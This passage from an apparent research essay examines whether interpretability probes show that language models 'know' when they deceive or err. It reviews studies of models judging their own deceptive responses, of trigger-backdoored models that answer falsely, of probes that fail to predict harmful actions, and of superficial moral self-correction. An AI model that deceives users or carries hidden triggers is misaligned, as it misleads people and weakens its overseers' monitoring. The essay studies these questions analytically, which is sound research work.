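Because both descriptions are of the same event, the probe detects how the text presents an act, and the tuned model's verdict changes with the presentation. This sensitivity to framing also differs from moral awareness. Konrad and colleagues found that the pathway responded much more to moral content than to positive or negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. Those descriptions don't judge anyone's conduct, so the comparison can't distinguish morality from etiquette or prudence. Liga and colleagues found little difference among these three.

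### Recognising deception afterwards

A study of deception shows that a model's later judgement of its response can differ widely from its state while writing it. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether their own finished responses were deceptive. Linear probes on the hidden states just before the verdict predicted whether another model had flagged the response as deceptive, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96.

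The researchers then applied these probes to hidden states recorded while the models wrote the responses. In pairs of responses to the same scenario, the deceptive one scored higher 66 to 69 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of a signal, because one random direction in twenty did so at least 73 percent of the time in Qwen and 82 percent in GPT-OSS. The researchers therefore "do not claim that recognition is represented during generation".

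The models' own reports suggest otherwise, but they are not evidence of what the models represented while writing. In a separate test, the researchers showed each model its finished response and asked it to work out what its reasoning would have been. A field labelled "AWARENESS_AT_GENERATION" asked whether the deception would have been apparent at the time. Qwen answered yes for 90 percent of the responses it labelled deceptive, but it could have inferred those answers from the text.

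The negative result is weak too. The researchers averaged the hidden states over whole responses, and differences in length account for much of the variation in those averages. A probe trained at one position can also fail at another because the same information lies in a different direction there, as in the transfer test. When the researchers used only the final answers, Qwen's figures were 75 and 78 percent, which is closer to a significant difference from the random directions but still not significant. These results don't settle whether the models represent their deception as they write.

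Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, found a similar problem with probes meant to warn of harmful behaviour, which detected the situation much better than what the model would do in it. From the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes could identify the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's next action scored 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common outcome.

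The deception study also shows why a forecast of factual error doesn't establish that a model knows it is lying. When a prompt told models to give false answers, they rated those answers as only 5 to 12 percent likely to be correct. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84 and 87 percent likely to be correct on average, so by their own ratings they were mistaken rather than lying. A correctness probe is trained to classify all answers, including lies, guesses and trained-in errors, as right or wrong, so its score can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

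### The claim that moral self-correction is superficial

In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of evidence to deny awareness. They told Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, to avoid stereotypes or toxic language, and its answers improved. But its hidden states hardly changed on their measure of immorality, which was similarity to a toxicity classifier's weights or to the hidden states of ten biased statements. For toxic text, this measure ranged only from about 1.03 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better.

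When they asked the model to make its text less toxic, it kept the offensive phrase and added harmless sentences in 87 percent of 300 cases. They concluded that self-correction is superficial and that models "often remain unaware" of the problem. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) treats its results as further support. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2025) adds a behavioural test and concludes that models are not "morally sensitive".

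The 2024 results show that the model failed to remove the phrase, but calling the model "unaware" is a stronger claim. In the paper's main example, a news report quotes a goalkeeper who called the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". The model's next version keeps the quotation but adds that many people considered the remark toxic and insensitive, so the model had produced text that identified the problem.

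The measure of immorality is also hard to interpret. A hidden state can resemble toxic text because the text contains an insult, even if the model also represents the insult as unacceptable. When the researchers put the right answer in the instruction, the model's accuracy on one task reached 100 percent, yet its hidden states still resembled the biased statements. A small change in the average similarity can also be important. A classifier that used the small differences in similarity predicted with 88 to 98 percent accuracy whether one instruction would correct an answer that another had left wrong.

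### When the words change a conclusion

Much of this language is harmless because no practical decision depends on it. An engineer might say that a small model "knows when it needs help" because the system uses a probe's score to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. Replacing "knows" with "has a state from which a probe predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.8" would not change how well the system works.

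That changes when the question is whether a model was honest. Suppose a probe at the colon gives a 40 percent chance of success on the Vedas question, and the model then answers "The Puranas". The probe's estimate doesn't show that the model knew this answer was wrong, because under sampling, another run could have produced "The Vedas" from exactly the same state at the colon. Calling the wrong answer a lie because of that state would mean calling the correct one a lie too.

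A low forecast may still be a reason to hedge. A model that states a guess as a certainty is overconfident, and it misleads the reader if it could have used the forecast to express doubt. Calling the answer a lie requires evidence that the model represented this particular answer as false when giving it, that this information was available to the process that produced the answer, and that the answer served to make the reader believe something false. A verdict on the finished answer could be part of the evidence for the first condition, but only if the model formed that verdict before committing to the answer.

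Gemma approved 68 percent of its wrong answers. Saying that it "knew" they were wrong makes the approvals sound dishonest, while saying that it had "forgotten" makes them sound innocent. Neither word is needed to explain an approval, which could result from a misplaced threshold, a judgement that tracks the model's commitment to an answer instead of the answer's truth, or a lack of information.

We can assign blame for a model's errors without settling whether the model is aware. A developer who ignores warnings from a reliable probe may be responsible for the errors it flagged, because the developer had the information and could have acted on it.
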